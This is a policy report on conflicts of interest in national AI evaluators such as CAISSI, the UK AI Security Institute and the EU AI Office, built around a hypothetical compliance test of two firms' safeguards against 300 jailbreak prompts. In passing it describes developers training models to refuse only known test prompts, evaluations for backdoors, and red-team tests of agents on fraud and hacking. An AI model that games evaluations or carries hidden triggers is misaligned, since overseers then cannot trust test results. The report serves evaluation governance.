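# Conflicts of interest in national AI evaluators: industry promotion, developer partnerships and the separation of functions

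## What national AI evaluators do and what judging compliance would add

A national AI evaluator is a government body that tests advanced AI models to find out what they can do and what harm they could cause. At least nine countries and the European Union have one. Their staff give a model tasks, then record and score what it does, sometimes before the developer releases it. Several of these bodies belong to ministries that also promote the national AI industry, and their access to unreleased models mostly depends on developers agreeing to provide it.

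Politicians have recently begun to call for an international agreement on AI, with independent checks on developers. National evaluators are natural candidates to do this because they already have the staff and test equipment. But they would have to judge companies from rival countries and companies at home by the same rule. Good tests alone would not be enough reason for people abroad to trust their verdicts.

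### The American, British and European bodies

The US evaluator is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name in autumn 2026. The new wording matches an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). According to the center's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its staff make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may endanger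 national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. They also assess American and "adversary" systems and serve as industry's main contact in government.

Published figures for the center's budget differ because some include a loan. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the budget at $10 million a year, the amount Congress appropriated. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million for 2026. The center also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to government technology. Spread over two years, the loan adds $5 million a year to the center's regular $10 million. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise the center's funding to $20 million.

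The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and is much larger than CAISI. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million. AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, and Transformer estimates its whole staff at over three times CAISI's. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI. The same package put another £60 million into a fund for investing in British AI companies.

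Neither body can order a company to do anything. Nobody at the frontier AI firms or in the federal government is legally obliged to listen to CAISI, the American center, as Transformer points out. AISI also lacks direct regulatory powers, though it seems to have more influence within its own government. When the United States blocked two of Anthropic's models in 2026, the Commerce Department formally made the decision. CAISI had apparently tested the technology days earlier, but its results seem to have had little influence. America's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, by contrast, crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and then sets national standards, according to the Associated Press.

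Westminster Brief records an exchange about this gap in the British House of Commons in May 2026. The MP Anneliese Dodds said that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. The minister replied that the law already made a number of those cases illegal and that the government would keep enforcing it. AISI, then, tests the model, and other bodies decide whether a company has broken the law.

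The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the exception, as it comes closest to being able to both evaluate models and judge compliance. The EU's AI Act of 2024 empowers the Commission to demand information from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, evaluate the models, and fine the companies, including foreign ones. But the Office has little power over companies that do not offer their models in Europe, and no country outside the EU has agreed to accept its findings.

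### The network and its joint tests

These three bodies meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, which matters a good deal for any plan for the network's members to judge Chinese firms.

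The members have run three joint tests, all mainly exercises in testing method. In the first, in November 2024, they tested a model on two different software platforms and compared their experiences. NIST's account of the lessons deals with process "rather than the output of the testing itself". The second, in February 2025, measured how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

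The third and largest exercise tested AI agents, systems in which a language model plans, uses software tools and carries out tasks by itself. Every member except the United States took part. A group led by Singapore gave two agents about 1,500 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. Another group, led by the United Kingdom, tested hacking skills, and the EU AI Office was one of the three members that ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

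The results show how unreliable such scores can be. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the work, reports that two language models used as graders disagreed with human graders on about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient than the humans for most languages. In the hacking tests, the agents ran into faults in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate what they can do. The participants also published every result under a code letter, so outsiders cannot tell which company's model did badly. That was acceptable for their purpose, because Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) state in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, the full report, that test results "are not the primary focus".

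In 2026 the Network began to write common rules. In February it published a first list of agreed practices, announced in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). In July it published a full guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), around a meeting in Seoul described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers tests that a computer can grade, but leaves out adversarial tests of a model's safeguards and the interpretation of results. Those limits are sensible for a first manual aimed at private testing firms, but the two omitted subjects are what an inspector of safeguards would need most.

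### No agreement in force covers foreign firms

As of early December 2026, no international agreement in force gives a national AI evaluator authority over another country's companies. There are proposals, and some governments have reached more limited understandings.

Britain has made the most developed proposal. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI among the G20 countries. One of its four principles is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries and promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The compact is an aim for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human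 control, calls for global action*, 2026). Nobody has yet said who the independent experts would be or whom they would answer to.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Associated Press, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, ABC News). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). None of these agreements involves inspecting companies. The Associated Press also found that the Trump administration did not say how it would monitor the voluntary safety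 pact that Trump asked American AI companies to join in September.

### Firms A and B

No such agreement exists, but suppose a group of states agrees that every advanced model on the market must have safeguards that withstand a specified attack. The Network uses "safeguards" to mean technical measures that developers add to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. The attack is a fixed list of 300 prompts, each meant to trick the model into helping with a cyberattack. Firm A is from the evaluator's own country and firm B is from a rival state. Someone accuses both of breaking the rule, and the evaluator must handle both complaints.

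Judging whether a firm has kept an agreement that its models will withstand an attack takes three separate steps. The evaluator first measures how often the attack works by running it on each model. It then interprets the results by deciding whether a model with that score has "withstood" the attack. Finally, it officially declares whether the firm has broken the agreement. This declaration is a compliance finding, which a measurement alone does not provide.

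Leaving aside the EU's legal powers, today's institutes mostly measure models, including foreign ones. They don't need permission when a developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it run. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. This finding measures the models' abilities and doesn't accuse either developer of wrongdoing. AISI comes closest to judging when it gives advice. According to a minister's answer from March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it measures capabilities and recommends ways to reduce risk.

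Measurement already leaves some room for choice. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says of the joint tests that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning that hacking results should be read alongside the computing budget behind them, because tests with little computing can miss what a model can do. An evaluator that puts ten times as much effort into testing firm B's model as firm A's may well find more wrong with it. Access differs as well. Firm A may let the evaluator test its product exactly as customers use it, while firm B's model may have to be run on the evaluator's own machines. The Network cautions that faulty configuration can make a model behave differently in that setting.

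Still, outsiders can check a lot of this. In its guidance, the Network asks evaluators to keep full logs, record the model version and every setting, repeat trials and report the uncertainty. With those records, a suspicious foreign government could rerun the test if it had access to the same model.

Interpretation is harder to check. Suppose the attack works in 6 of 300 attempts, or 2%, on each model. The agreement does not settle whether a model with that failure rate has withstood the attack. Adding a 1% limit would still leave room for dispute. If the attempts are independent, 6 successes in 300 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.7% to 4.3% (the usual 95% interval). A strict reader could fail the firm because 2% is over the limit, while a cautious reader could conclude that nobody has shown a breach because the true rate could be below 1%. Both readings are defensible, so an evaluator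 could apply the strict one to firm B and the cautious one to firm A without changing any data.

The evaluator can also do this through its counting rule. Suppose that in four of the six successes the model began to help and then stopped. In the third joint test, Seah and colleagues scored both partial and full execution of a harmful task as failures. Under that rule, both firms have a rate of 2%. If the evaluator counts only complete answers, two successes remain, the rate drops to 0.7% and the firm passes. Some cases will be unclear even to careful people, since the same report says "there may be inherent subjectivity in interpreting task intent". The margins are also tiny. If two graders disagree about one attempt in fifty, they disagree about six attempts, which equals the total number of successes, and the grader models in the joint test disagreed with humans far more often than that.

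By the time an evaluator has to declare a breach, most of the open questions are no longer about the model. One firm may have repaired the flaw the week after the test. Another may have published its model's weights, and a different company may have removed the safeguards before selling the model. Someone has to decide whether the original firm is responsible for that, whether it should have been warned first, how sure the evaluator must be before accusing anyone, and whether a small lapse is worth a diplomatic dispute. Courts and regulators settle such questions with rules of evidence, rights of reply and appeals. AI testing has no equivalent procedures, and the people who do it were not hired for their ability to make these judgments.

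A better-drafted agreement could remove some of the discretion by setting the limit, the counting rule, the number of attempts and the treatment of uncertainty in an annex. The attack itself is harder to deal with. If the 300 prompts are public, both firms can train their models to refuse those prompts and little else. The Network warns that a model trained on a test's contents may score higher than it would on fresh material, and suggests keeping questions or answers private. But if the evaluator keeps the prompts private, firm B's government cannot rerun the test and has to trust the evaluator even for the count of six.

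## What counts as a conflict of interest

If firm B's government has to trust the evaluator's count, it will want to know whether the evaluator has a reason to favour firm A. Most people would say the evaluator has a conflict of interest if it belongs to a ministry that is also responsible for helping the national AI industry grow. The main definitions support this view. A serious objection is that promoting industry is part of the ministry's lawful work, and nobody at the evaluator makes money from it.

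Davis and Johnston (2009), in *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions*, date the first court case that used "conflict of interest" in roughly its present sense to 1949. Black's Law Dictionary had no entry for the term until 1979, and professions still disagree about what it covers.

### The main definitions

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Michael Davis's encyclopedia entry *Conflict of Interest*. A person has a conflict of interest if and only if somebody relies on the person to exercise judgement for them, and the person has an interest that tends to interfere with exercising that judgement properly. The "person" can be an organisation.

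Davis uses "judgement" to mean the ability to decide correctly more often than a clerk with a rulebook and the same information. Reading a gauge takes no judgement. If two people read it differently, one has made a mistake, and it is easy to find out which. When a decision takes judgement, two competent people can disagree without either being obviously wrong. Counting how often a fully specified attack works is close to reading a gauge, but deciding whether a model that fails 2% of the time has "withstood" the attack takes judgement.

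Davis defines an interest as any influence, loyalty, concern or emotion that makes someone's judgement less reliable than usual without making them incompetent. Money and family are the common ones, but love, gratitude and a person's own earlier statements also count. What counts as "proper exercise" of judgement depends on what people ordinarily expect, what the person has promised, and what laws and professional codes require, so it can change. For example, Davis thinks American civil engineers probably had no duty to weigh environmental harm until the second half of the twentieth century.

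In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) distinguishes primary from secondary interests. The primary interest is what a judgement is supposed to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. A secondary interest is something else that could bias that judgement, such as financial gain. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which judgement about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced" by a secondary one (quoted in Spevick 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*).

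The US Institute of Medicine built on Thompson's work in a 2009 report about doctors and drug companies. The report defines a conflict of interest, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or actions. It adds that most secondary interests are legitimate within limits, and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. It also explains that rules on conflicts of interest concentrate on money because money is easier to count and regulate than friendship or ambition, though not necessarily more corrupting. Rules focused on money suit AI evaluators poorly, because their secondary interests are mostly things like a minister's approval, the growth of an industry or continued access to unreleased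 models.

For a compliance finding, the primary interest is determining correctly whether the firm kept the agreement. All the states in the agreement, including firm B's, rely on that answer.

### Bias, corruption, capture and competing goals

An evaluator can have a conflict of interest even when every verdict it gives is correct. Suppose an attack never works on firm A's model but works half the time on firm B's. The evaluator passes A and fails B, as any honest outsider would. It still has a conflict, because its circumstances create a risk of bias. The Office of Research Integrity's *Conflicts of Interest*, US government guidance for researchers, likewise treats a conflict as a feature of the situation, not of anyone's behaviour.

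Bias is a tendency for verdicts to lean in one direction, and it can arise even when the judge has no interest in the result. The lenient grader models in the third joint test, for example, had no stake in the outcome.

A conflict of interest does not determine which way a judgment will be biased. *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"* discusses an engineer who sits on a university committee that awards grants while applying for one. The engineer may mark rival proposals down, or may "bend over backward to be fair" and mark them too generously. Even the engineer can't tell which. An evaluator worried about looking patriotic could overcorrect in the same way and be too lenient with firm B.

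An evaluator's interests matter even if people can check its verdicts. The Institute of Medicine rejected doctors' argument that people should judge their decisions and leave their interests alone. Outsiders can rarely establish anyone's motives, and trying to do so is slow and intrusive. Many of the people affected by a decision can't judge whether it was sound, and those who can may find out only after the damage. Many decisions, like the one about the 2% failure rate, are also close calls with a plausible reason on each side, so acceptance may depend on whether people trust whoever made them.

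A conflict of interest can exist without corruption, which is an actual abuse. According to the political scientist Clement Vose's entry in the same online collection as Davis's, people in the nineteenth century called it corruption whenever an official put private advantage before public duty. Later they kept that word for blatant cases and used "conflict of interest" for less obvious ones, where rules are meant to prevent temptation. *Conflicts of Interest and Self-Dealing in the Professions* (Carson 2004) quotes Davis's remark that taking a bribe is disloyalty or a crime, while the offer of one can create a conflict of interest. For example, an official who is considering firm A's offer of money for a pass has a conflict of interest, and becomes corrupt by agreeing to it.

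Regulatory capture is also different from a conflict of interest. In the words of a legal study also titled *Conflict of Interest*, the phrase suggests a decision-maker "caught by certain interest groups". Capture usually takes time and involves action by the industry, such as lobbying or hiring. An evaluator with a promotion mandate has a conflict from its first day, before any company tries to influence it. Capture can also happen to a body that began with a single duty, though once its officials feel loyal to the firms, they have a conflict in Davis's sense too.

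Finally, an agency can have competing goals, none of which is secondary. The Institute calls this a conflict of obligation. Its example is a doctor who owes confidentiality to a patient with a contagious disease but also owes protection to other people. AI evaluators often face this kind of problem. Publishing the 300 prompts lets other governments check the result, but it also gives the attack to anyone who wants to use it. Both considerations are part of making AI safer, so the choice is hard but isn't a conflict of interest.

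### The dispute over "apparent" and "potential" conflicts

Many codes tell people to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, which the Institute of Medicine thinks is a mistake. Contrasting "perceived" conflicts with "actual" ones implies that there is no real conflict until someone gives in to temptation, and by then the problem is mainly misconduct. A loose idea of appearances also lets uninformed people accuse those who have acted properly.

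For judges and auditors, however, appearances matter too. Dudzinski, reviewing the book *Conflict of Interest in the Professions*, reports David Luban's argument that the appearance of impropriety is enough to threaten the credibility of a judge's ruling, because justice must be "seen to be done". According to Davis and Johnston, American accountants' rules require auditors to be independent both in fact and in appearance.

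Some of this disagreement is about words. By Davis's useful test, a conflict is only apparent if more information would dispel it. Suppose a newspaper reports that the evaluator's director owns shares in firm A, but the shares belong to someone with the same name. That conflict is apparent, and a register of interests would dispel it. More information about the ministry would only confirm that it promotes firm A's industry, so calling its conflict apparent understates it.

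In a harder case that Carson raises, an official's duties clash with the interests of a cousin whom the official doesn't care about. Carson would call this conflict apparent, not actual, because the official has no difficulty doing the job. By the same reasoning, an evaluator whose staff and managers were indifferent to the national industry would have no actual conflict. But firm B's government cannot observe their indifference. Martin and Gabard, whom Dudzinski quotes, offer a definition that avoids this problem by also counting interests that would threaten the duties of "a typical person having their role". That definition is better for judging a foreign institution, because an outsider can apply it without knowing what the staff and managers care about.

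A conflict of interest is a risk, so it exists even if nobody has given in to the competing interest. Calling it a "potential conflict" for that reason is misleading. The term makes more sense when the role that would create the conflict does not exist yet. For example, if an international agreement gave the American and British evaluators the job of judging foreign firms, a potential conflict would become an actual one, even if their staff and ministries stayed the same.

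The severity of a conflict matters more than what it is called. The Institute looks at the likelihood of undue influence, which rises with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the decision-maker's discretion. It also looks at the possible harm, which depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects and whether anyone can hold the decision-maker to account. A precise annex to the agreement would not change the strength of the evaluator's interest in firm A, but it would reduce the evaluator's discretion to act on it.

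### People and institutions

A tester who owns shares in firm A has an individual conflict of interest, which a manager can resolve by giving the case to someone else. Reassignment doesn't work when the conflict belongs to the institution, such as when the ministry wants firm A to succeed, because the replacement tester works for the same minister.

Davis and Johnston explain that a conflict for one lawyer generally counts as a conflict for every lawyer in the firm, which is why law firms check for conflicts before taking on a client.

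An institution's conflict can also become a personal one. E. Haavi Morreim's entry on health care, published alongside those of Davis and Vose, describes nurses whose duty to follow the hospital's orders clashes with what they think is best for the patient. This is a conflict of obligation, but it becomes a conflict of interest when the nurse risks personal harm, such as dismissal, for taking the patient's side. A tester who expects a finding against firm A to end their own promising career is in much the same position, even if they own no shares in the firm and have no friends there.

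The Institute regards payments to an individual as generally more troubling than payments to an institution that oversees how the money is spent. But it also says that the motives behind institutional decisions are usually even harder to see than personal motives.

### Seven threats to an auditor's independence

Accountants often speak of "threats to independence" instead of "conflicts of interest". The most detailed list of these threats for public bodies comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. Its current standards, announced in *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), cover performance audits that begin on or after December 15, 2025. GAO wrote the standards for auditors, and they do not bind AI evaluators, but the seven threats in the part titled *Independence* apply quite well to evaluators too. The AI cases below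 are invented.

| Threat | What could distort the auditor's judgement | An AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest | The evaluator expects to lose early access to firm A's models if it finds a breach |
| Self-review | Having to judge its own earlier work | The evaluator helped firm A to design the safeguards that it must now test |
| Bias | Political, ideological or social convictions | The lead tester believes that no company from the rival state can be honest, and reads unclear answers against firm B |
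| Familiarity | A close or long relationship | The same testers have worked with firm A's safety team for three years |
| Undue influence | Pressure from outside the audit body | A minister's office wants the finding on firm A held back until after a trade summit |
| Management participation | Taking on management's role | An official from the evaluator votes on firm A's decisions to release models |
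| Structural | The audit body's place within government | The evaluator must test a model that its own ministry built |

One circumstance can create several threats. The official who votes on releases would later have to judge the safeguards of a model they had agreed to release, which is also self-review. GAO therefore asks auditors to assess threats both individually and together.

GAO's structural threat arises when an auditor examines the government body above it, whereas firm A is a private company. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* allows a government body's internal auditors to count as independent when they audit outside parties such as contractors, provided that nothing else impairs their independence. A ministry that promotes firm A falls between these two cases, because it isn't the party under test but has a stake in the result. The threat to its evaluator comes less from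 the reporting line itself than from how the ministry can use its position. GAO's examples of undue influence include outside interference with appointments and pay, limits on resources, and the authority to overrule what auditors write.

Under GAO's rules, a threat to an auditor's independence is at an acceptable level if a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the auditor is independent. This imaginary person has the relevant skills and weighs all the facts, including any safeguards. If the auditor can't reduce the threat to that level, it should normally decline or stop the work.

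Imagining a third party is sensible within one country, where a court or legislature can play that role. Nobody can play it between rival states. Firm B's government may be informed but unreasonable, or it may have good reasons for suspicion that it can't share. The standard can still help separate objections based on an actual tie from those that would apply to any foreigner.

### Whether a lawful duty can be a secondary interest

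Ministries promote industry because the law requires it or ministers tell them to. It seems odd to class this with the luggage and free trips that drug companies have given doctors.

There is a good case that a duty to promote the national industry is not a conflict of interest. Growth and safety might both be legitimate public goals, with neither clearly coming first, in which case the Institute would call the tension between them a conflict of obligation. Vose reports that the New York City Bar Association, whose study shaped American thinking on the subject, separated personal conflicts of interest from "conflicts of policy" and treated the latter as a proper part of politics. Davis's definition can also support this view, because what counts as proper judgement depends partly on the law. An evaluator is doing its job if it considers the national industry because a legislature told it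 to.

But lawyers do call a clash between two lawful duties a conflict of interest. A lawyer who must argue for something on behalf of one client and oppose it on behalf of another has a conflict, even though both duties are real. Davis and Johnston point out that the Institute's report would classify this as a conflict of obligation. GAO also accepts that a law can itself impair an auditor's independence, for example by making the auditor a voting member of an organisation's board.

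Whether an evaluator's interest in growth creates a conflict depends on which task it is doing and for whom. When it advises its own minister on AI policy, growth and safety may both be primary interests. When it declares whether a firm has kept an international agreement, other states rely on that judgement, and they agreed to a rule about safeguards. One country's legislature cannot change what the others are entitled to expect. Davis's account also allows for this, since proper judgement depends partly on what the judge has invited people to expect.

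Industry promotion is therefore a secondary interest when an evaluator makes compliance findings. One test is whether the evaluator could publish its reason in the finding. No other state would accept "firm A passes because a failure would hurt our exports". If the agreement made economic hardship an excuse, the evaluator could properly consider it, as long as it also considered firm B's hardship. The risk to firm B is the same even if the problem is called a conflict of obligation.

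### Hard cases

Suppose the test is fully automated, so that a program sends the 300 prompts, grades the answers by a fixed rule and prints "pass" or "fail". Running it involves no conflict of interest under Davis's definition, because nobody exercises judgement. An official might be tempted to alter the log, but Davis does not count every temptation as a conflict. Someone who looks after a colleague's private laboratory notebooks may badly want to read them, but has nothing to decide and so has no conflict in the strict sense. The Institute's definition covers "actions" as well as judgement and would include the tempted official. So would a definition that Carson defended in 1994, which depends on whether someone has difficulty carrying out official duties.

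The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because automation mostly moves the judgement to an earlier stage. Someone has to choose the prompts, the grading rule and the computing budget, and decide which firm to test first and what to do when the equipment fails, as it did in the joint hacking tests. An evaluator with an interest in one firm can favour it much more easily if the evaluator makes these decisions after seeing that firm's results than if all the states make them together beforehand.

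An evaluator that promotes the whole world's AI industry has no reason to prefer firm A to firm B, so firm B's government would not need to worry about national partiality. The evaluator would still have a conflict of interest. With a 2% failure rate and a vague rule, it would be inclined to pass both firms, putting at risk the people the safeguards were meant to protect. It might instead treat one careless company harshly to protect the reputation of the rest. Equal treatment of firms is therefore not enough to show that an evaluator is free of conflicts.

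An evaluator can also have a conflict of interest because it is hostile to one of its own country's firms, for example if the government has quarrelled publicly with firm A and would like to see it fail. Definitions that mention only gain handle this case badly, but Davis says that a drug tester has an interest if the drug's inventor is "a friend or enemy", and Carson's definition includes a desire to "promote (or thwart)" someone's interests. Firm A is the one with grounds for complaint. The conflict doesn't settle how far other states should discount the evaluator's verdicts, since a favourable finding from a hostile evaluator may be more credible than one from a friendly evaluator.

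An evaluator that reads the 2% strictly against firm A may have high standards rather than any hostility to the firm, if it would read the figure just as strictly against firm B. An evaluator that has published two reports calling firm A's safeguards weak is a harder case. It may have been right both times, but it now has a reputation to defend, and Davis counts prior statements among the interests that can make judgement less reliable. Almost any experienced evaluator will have made such statements, which is a reason to ask how strong the interest is before disqualifying anyone for having it.

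## Mandates to promote a national industry

The strength of an evaluator's conflict of interest depends partly on what its government has told it to do. A promotion mandate is an instruction, in law or from a minister, to advance a country's industry. The American evaluator has an explicit one, which includes defending American technology against foreign regulation. South Korea's institute and the EU AI Office also have promotion mandates, and the EU AI Office investigates companies as well. The founding mission of Britain's AISI doesn't include one, although both departments that have housed it promote the British AI industry.

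### The American instructions

The oldest American instruction to promote industry dates from August 23, 1988, when Congress renamed the National Bureau of Standards, founded under a 1901 law, as NIST. Its new purpose, set out in the U.S. Code's *Findings and purposes* (2021), was to "enhance the competitiveness of American industry" while keeping up its traditional work on measurement. Congress said that precise measurements and standards "help United States industry and manufacturing concerns compete strongly in world markets". It also listed public safety among the things that good measurement supports. Nothing in these passages directs NIST to skew a measurement in favour of an American company.

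The US AI Safety Institute worked under the same law. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) argues that a tension between the interests of industry and those of academia and civil society "was always present" at NIST because the agency is part of the Commerce Department.

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI and gave it more specific instructions. In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), he criticised regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised both that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards" and that their systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory". Lutnick had been clearer at an awards ceremony a week earlier, where he said that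 people want somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" but that "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

Besides its agreements with developers and its tests of their models, CAISI received these tasks in the statement:

- develop security guidelines and help industry to write voluntary standards
- assess the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition
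- look for vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems
- coordinate with other agencies
- represent US interests abroad

The list on NIST's current page for CAISSI is almost word for word the same, apart from "SI" in place of "AI". The tasks come from a Secretary's announcement, so a later Secretary could presumably change them the same way, but only Congress can change the 1988 purpose.

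The White House added to CAISI's duties in July 2025, when its AI Action Plan (full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) gave the center seventeen tasks, by the count in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. The task closest to compliance work is helping to write guidelines that other agencies can use to test AI systems for "compliance with existing law". CAISI also helps to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, and works with leading American developers to protect their innovations from security risks. The White House's introduction to the plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, describes a "race to achieve global dominance".

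### Four kinds of clause

Four kinds of clause matter here: those covering the host department's economic mission, advocacy for domestic firms abroad, assessment of international competition, and control of standards. Some affect firm A, the domestic company, differently from firm B, its foreign rival.

The host department's economic mission is the broadest of these mandates and probably the weakest. It includes NIST's 1988 purpose and the Commerce Department's export work. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* places that export work at the centre of the administration's AI policy. Under the Action Plan, the department is to gather proposals for exporting complete packages of American AI technology. When it approved chip exports to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, it said this would "promote continued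 American AI dominance", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*.

A finding against firm A could prevent sales that the department is trying to win, so the mission conflicts with judging firm A. The mission also conflicts with judging firm B if the two compete for the same customers, because a finding against B would help A. But the Commerce Department serves many industries, and firm A's American competitors might welcome A's failure. A general duty to American industry gives a tester no reason to favor A over them.

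Advocacy abroad creates a more direct conflict. CAISI is supposed "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An international agreement on safeguards would subject American companies to rules that foreign governments helped to write, and a finding that one of those companies broke the rules would give the same governments an argument for stricter ones. A rule the United States has signed is arguably not "unnecessary", which may settle whether CAISI should accept it, but CAISI would still have to decide how to apply it. If it had to decide whether a 2% failure rate breaks the agreement, its mandate would give it a reason to prefer the lenient reading, because the strict one is more burdensome.

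The effect on firm B is less clear. The clause protects only American technologies, but a strict reading against B would set a precedent that B's government could use against A. If CAISI expects other governments to apply its precedents to American firms, it has some reason to be lenient with both firms. Otherwise, it can be strict with B without hurting A.

The advocacy also extends to the Network, where evaluators agree on methods. The United States stayed out of the third joint test, but CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025 and helped them agree on testing practices. So far, Oduro's 2025 view that Lutnick's instructions put the Network "into question" and that CAISI wanted "capture" instead of collaboration looks too strong. NIST explained in February 2026 that CAISI took part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian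 influence". It added that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests", so CAISI evidently sees technical cooperation and advocacy as parts of one job.

Assessing international competition is the least promotional of the four. A Secretary who wants to know how far Chinese models lag behind American ones needs an accurate answer, and flattering firm A would defeat that purpose. The conflict arises over access to firm B's models. If CAISSI's staff inspected an unreleased model from firm B under an agreement, they would learn things their colleagues need for reports on "adversary" systems and for the intelligence work in the Action Plan. Firm B's government could refuse the inspection for that reason, even if it expected an honest evaluation. Firm A would risk much less by giving its own government the same access.

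Control of testing standards can favour one firm over another before any test takes place. CAISI works with NIST staff "to ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". Suppose firm A's model often begins to answer a dangerous request and then stops, while firm B's model either refuses outright or answers in full. A standard that counts only complete answers as failures favours A, whereas one that also counts partial answers favours B. If the United States gets a standard adopted that favours an American firm, even a scrupulous tester who applies it will produce results that favour that firm.

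"Dominance" may mean more than other countries adopting American standards because they are good, since the White House also links standards to market power. Its site for these policies, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, predicts that whoever builds the largest ecosystem "will set the global standards and reap the economic and security rewards".

### Different questions for different countries' models

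The American mandate also sets some tests according to the developer's nationality. CAISI tests models from developers of any country for dangerous capabilities, but its task of looking for malign influence and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a secret signal sets off) mentions only adversaries' systems. The Action Plan adds an evaluation, for Chinese models alone, of how closely they follow Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as "clearly focused on increasingly popular models from Chinese developers".

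The division between American and foreign models isn't absolute. Lutnick's statement also mentions threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", and CAISI's plans in December 2025 included general research on how feasible it is to detect backdoors. The Action Plan also sets a political condition that applies to American models, since it says the government should buy language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias". But that is a condition for selling to the government, and the instruction to publish evaluations of political alignment covers only Chinese models.

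This is a reasonable division of work for a national security agency. A rival government may have a motive to plant a backdoor in software that Americans will use, and the US government has other ways of dealing with American companies. It would be unfair in a compliance system, because the evaluator would check one firm more thoroughly than others that must follow the same rules.

Testing one firm's model for fewer kinds of fault than another's can produce unequal findings even if every test is sound. Suppose an agreement forbids six kinds of fault, and the evaluator tests firm A's model for three of them and firm B's for all six. Each model has a 20% chance of having each fault, independently of the others, and the test results are always correct. The evaluator then has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of finding at least one fault in A's model and a 74% chance (1 − 0.8⁶) of finding at least one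 in B's. On average it finds 0.6 faults in A's model and 1.2 in B's, although the expected number of faults in each model is 1.2.

False alarms put firm B at a further disadvantage. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate and both models are faultless, firm A has a 14% chance of being falsely accused at least once, and firm B has a 26% chance.

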